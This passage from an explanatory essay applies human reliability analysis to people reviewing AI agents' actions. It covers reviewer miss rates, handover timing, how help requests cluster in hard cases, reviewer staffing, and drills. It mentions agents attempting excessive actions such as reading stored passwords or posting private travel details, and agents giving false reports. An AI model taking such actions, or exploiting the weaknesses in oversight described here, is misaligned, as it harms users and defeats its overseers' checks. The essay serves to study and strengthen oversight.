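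Another group first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up, and then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed a phone call to confirm a flight, which the user might well have welcomed. But 21 to 48 percent, depending on the group, also allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

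Neither experiment set a time limit, but a browser game did. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from the game, in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. They missed 12 percent of obviously destructive commands and 35 percent of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords. They approved one familiar-looking script 65 percent of the time, although they could see in the log just above it that the script would send data to an outside server. According to scalex.dev, Anthropic has also reported an internal study in which 1,053 testers missed 86 percent of threats.

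Some individual threats were easier to catch, but the overall rates in these studies run from 0.24 to 0.86, at least eight times the 0.03 for the 30-minute case. If s is 0.2 and h is 0.55, the failure probability is 0.64, and halving h would reduce it to 0.42. Improving the overseer therefore matters unless the overseer is already about as reliable as the crew in the 30-minute case.

The rates could be too high for real work, since the volunteers and players had little to lose and no specialist training. They could also be too low, because between a third and a half of the actions in these tests were unsafe or excessive, whereas a real reviewer might see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that it costs more to keep people vigilant as AI errors become rarer.

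Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped reviews when they were short of time. Other people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right.

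### Requests that come from the hard cases

An average failure rate can also mislead because an AI system doesn't ask for help at random. Suppose that people fail 1 percent of the time in 95 percent of situations, and 90 percent of the time in the rest. Their average failure probability is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.05.

If the AI system asks for help in 5 percent of the easy situations and 95 percent of the hard ones, half of its requests come from hard situations. The failure probability after a request is then

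0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.90 ≈ 0.46.

An analyst who tested people on a random sample of situations would therefore understate h about eightfold. If the system instead sent requests in only 1 percent of the easy situations, h would rise to about 0.75. The number of failures would hardly change, but they would make up a larger share of the requests because there would be fewer easy ones.

The example assumes that people and AI systems find the same situations hard, which is often untrue. In the camping task, the agent lacked information that the user could have supplied in seconds. For requests like this, h could be lower than average. The person is more likely to err when both lack the same information, for example because an instrument has failed. Cohen and Hutter's agent also defers whenever all its plans have a worst-case value of zero, and the mentor may have no better option.

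*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a modestly accurate AI system can make a team much safer if its errors differ from a person's. Suppose the system misses 30 percent of hazards and the person misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, 6 percent of hazards get past both. If the person checks after the system and THERP's formula for high dependence applies, 18 percent get past both. To find out which figure is closer, an analyst would have to test people on the hazards that the system misses.

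### What analysts and regulators have proposed

Human reliability analysts have only begun to study people who oversee AI. The research that Xiao and colleagues reviewed in 2025 mostly uses AI to improve human reliability analysis, for example by detecting fatigue in operators. Skogstad and colleagues consider how existing methods might cover an AI system. An analyst using SPAR-H could account for the system under the control interface, complexity or training, but nobody chose the multipliers with such systems in mind. Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts could easily overestimate the reliability of people who rarely act but still have to take control when needed.

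Other work looks for possible failures without quantifying them. Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* applies human reliability methods to aviation because AI may create conflicts between a system and its operator. The consultancy Human Reliability wants to extend SHERPA, an established method for predicting human errors, to teams of people and AI. It is concerned about the "handback problem", in which a person who has been passively monitoring a system must suddenly solve a problem despite rusty skills and an incomplete understanding of the situation.

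For the AI system itself, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but a modern AI model doesn't divide into such parts and may fail in new ways. If an analyst can only place s between 0.01 and 0.1, calculating h to two decimal places adds little.

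*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the probability that an AI failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. This estimate has the advantage of covering missed requests as well as human errors.

European law sets no maximum error rate for human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that other safeguards leave. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight can easily fail and that researchers do not yet understand what makes it effective.

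*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a matter of organisation as well as display design. Having a person approve every decision gives them the most control, but it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Overseers need to know that they may overrule the system, and doing so must not harm their careers. A company that ignored these conditions could have a person approve every decision and still have an h close to 1.

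### Where the methods can help

Human reliability analysis can show that a handover will not work, even if it cannot show that one is safe. Suppose an automatic system handles the fault in the 30-minute case at first, then stops and alerts the crew. The crew needs a median of 16 minutes, and the table uses the NRC's default sigma of 0.28.

| Handover at minute | Time available | P_t |
|---|---|---|
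| 5 | 25 minutes | 0.055 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 0.21 |
| 15 | 15 minutes | 0.59 |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 1, because execution alone takes 10 minutes |

An analyst can reject a handover at minute 20 without any data about the AI system. If P_t alone is too high for the safety argument, adding the other ways to fail can only raise the total probability of failure. The earlier figures are also probably optimistic, since the crew must find out what the system has already done.

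The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how many reviewers an organisation needs. At 33 seconds per decision, the median for the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested, one reviewer could handle at most about 110 requests an hour without a break. If agents sent 200 an hour, the organisation would need at least two reviewers to allow 33 seconds for each. A single reviewer would have only 18 seconds per request, close to the 16 seconds people took with the short description, when they approved 55 percent of unsafe actions. Haste may not have caused those errors, because people with that display also had less information.

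Designers can also compare alternatives without knowing the exact error rates. Suppose a system waits 60 seconds for a reviewer's answer, and reviewers' times have a median of 33 seconds and a sigma of 0.5. About 12 percent of answers come too late. Cancelling the action in those cases usually causes only a delay, while going ahead means none of them are reviewed, so cancelling is the better default wherever stopping is safe.

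Drills could replace borrowed estimates with measurements. An organisation could add known unsafe requests to its reviewers' ordinary work and record how many they catch and how long they take. These should be rare enough that reviewers don't come to expect them, though collecting enough trials will then take longer. Some test requests should include false reports from the agent, so the drill also tests whether reviewers check what the agent has done.
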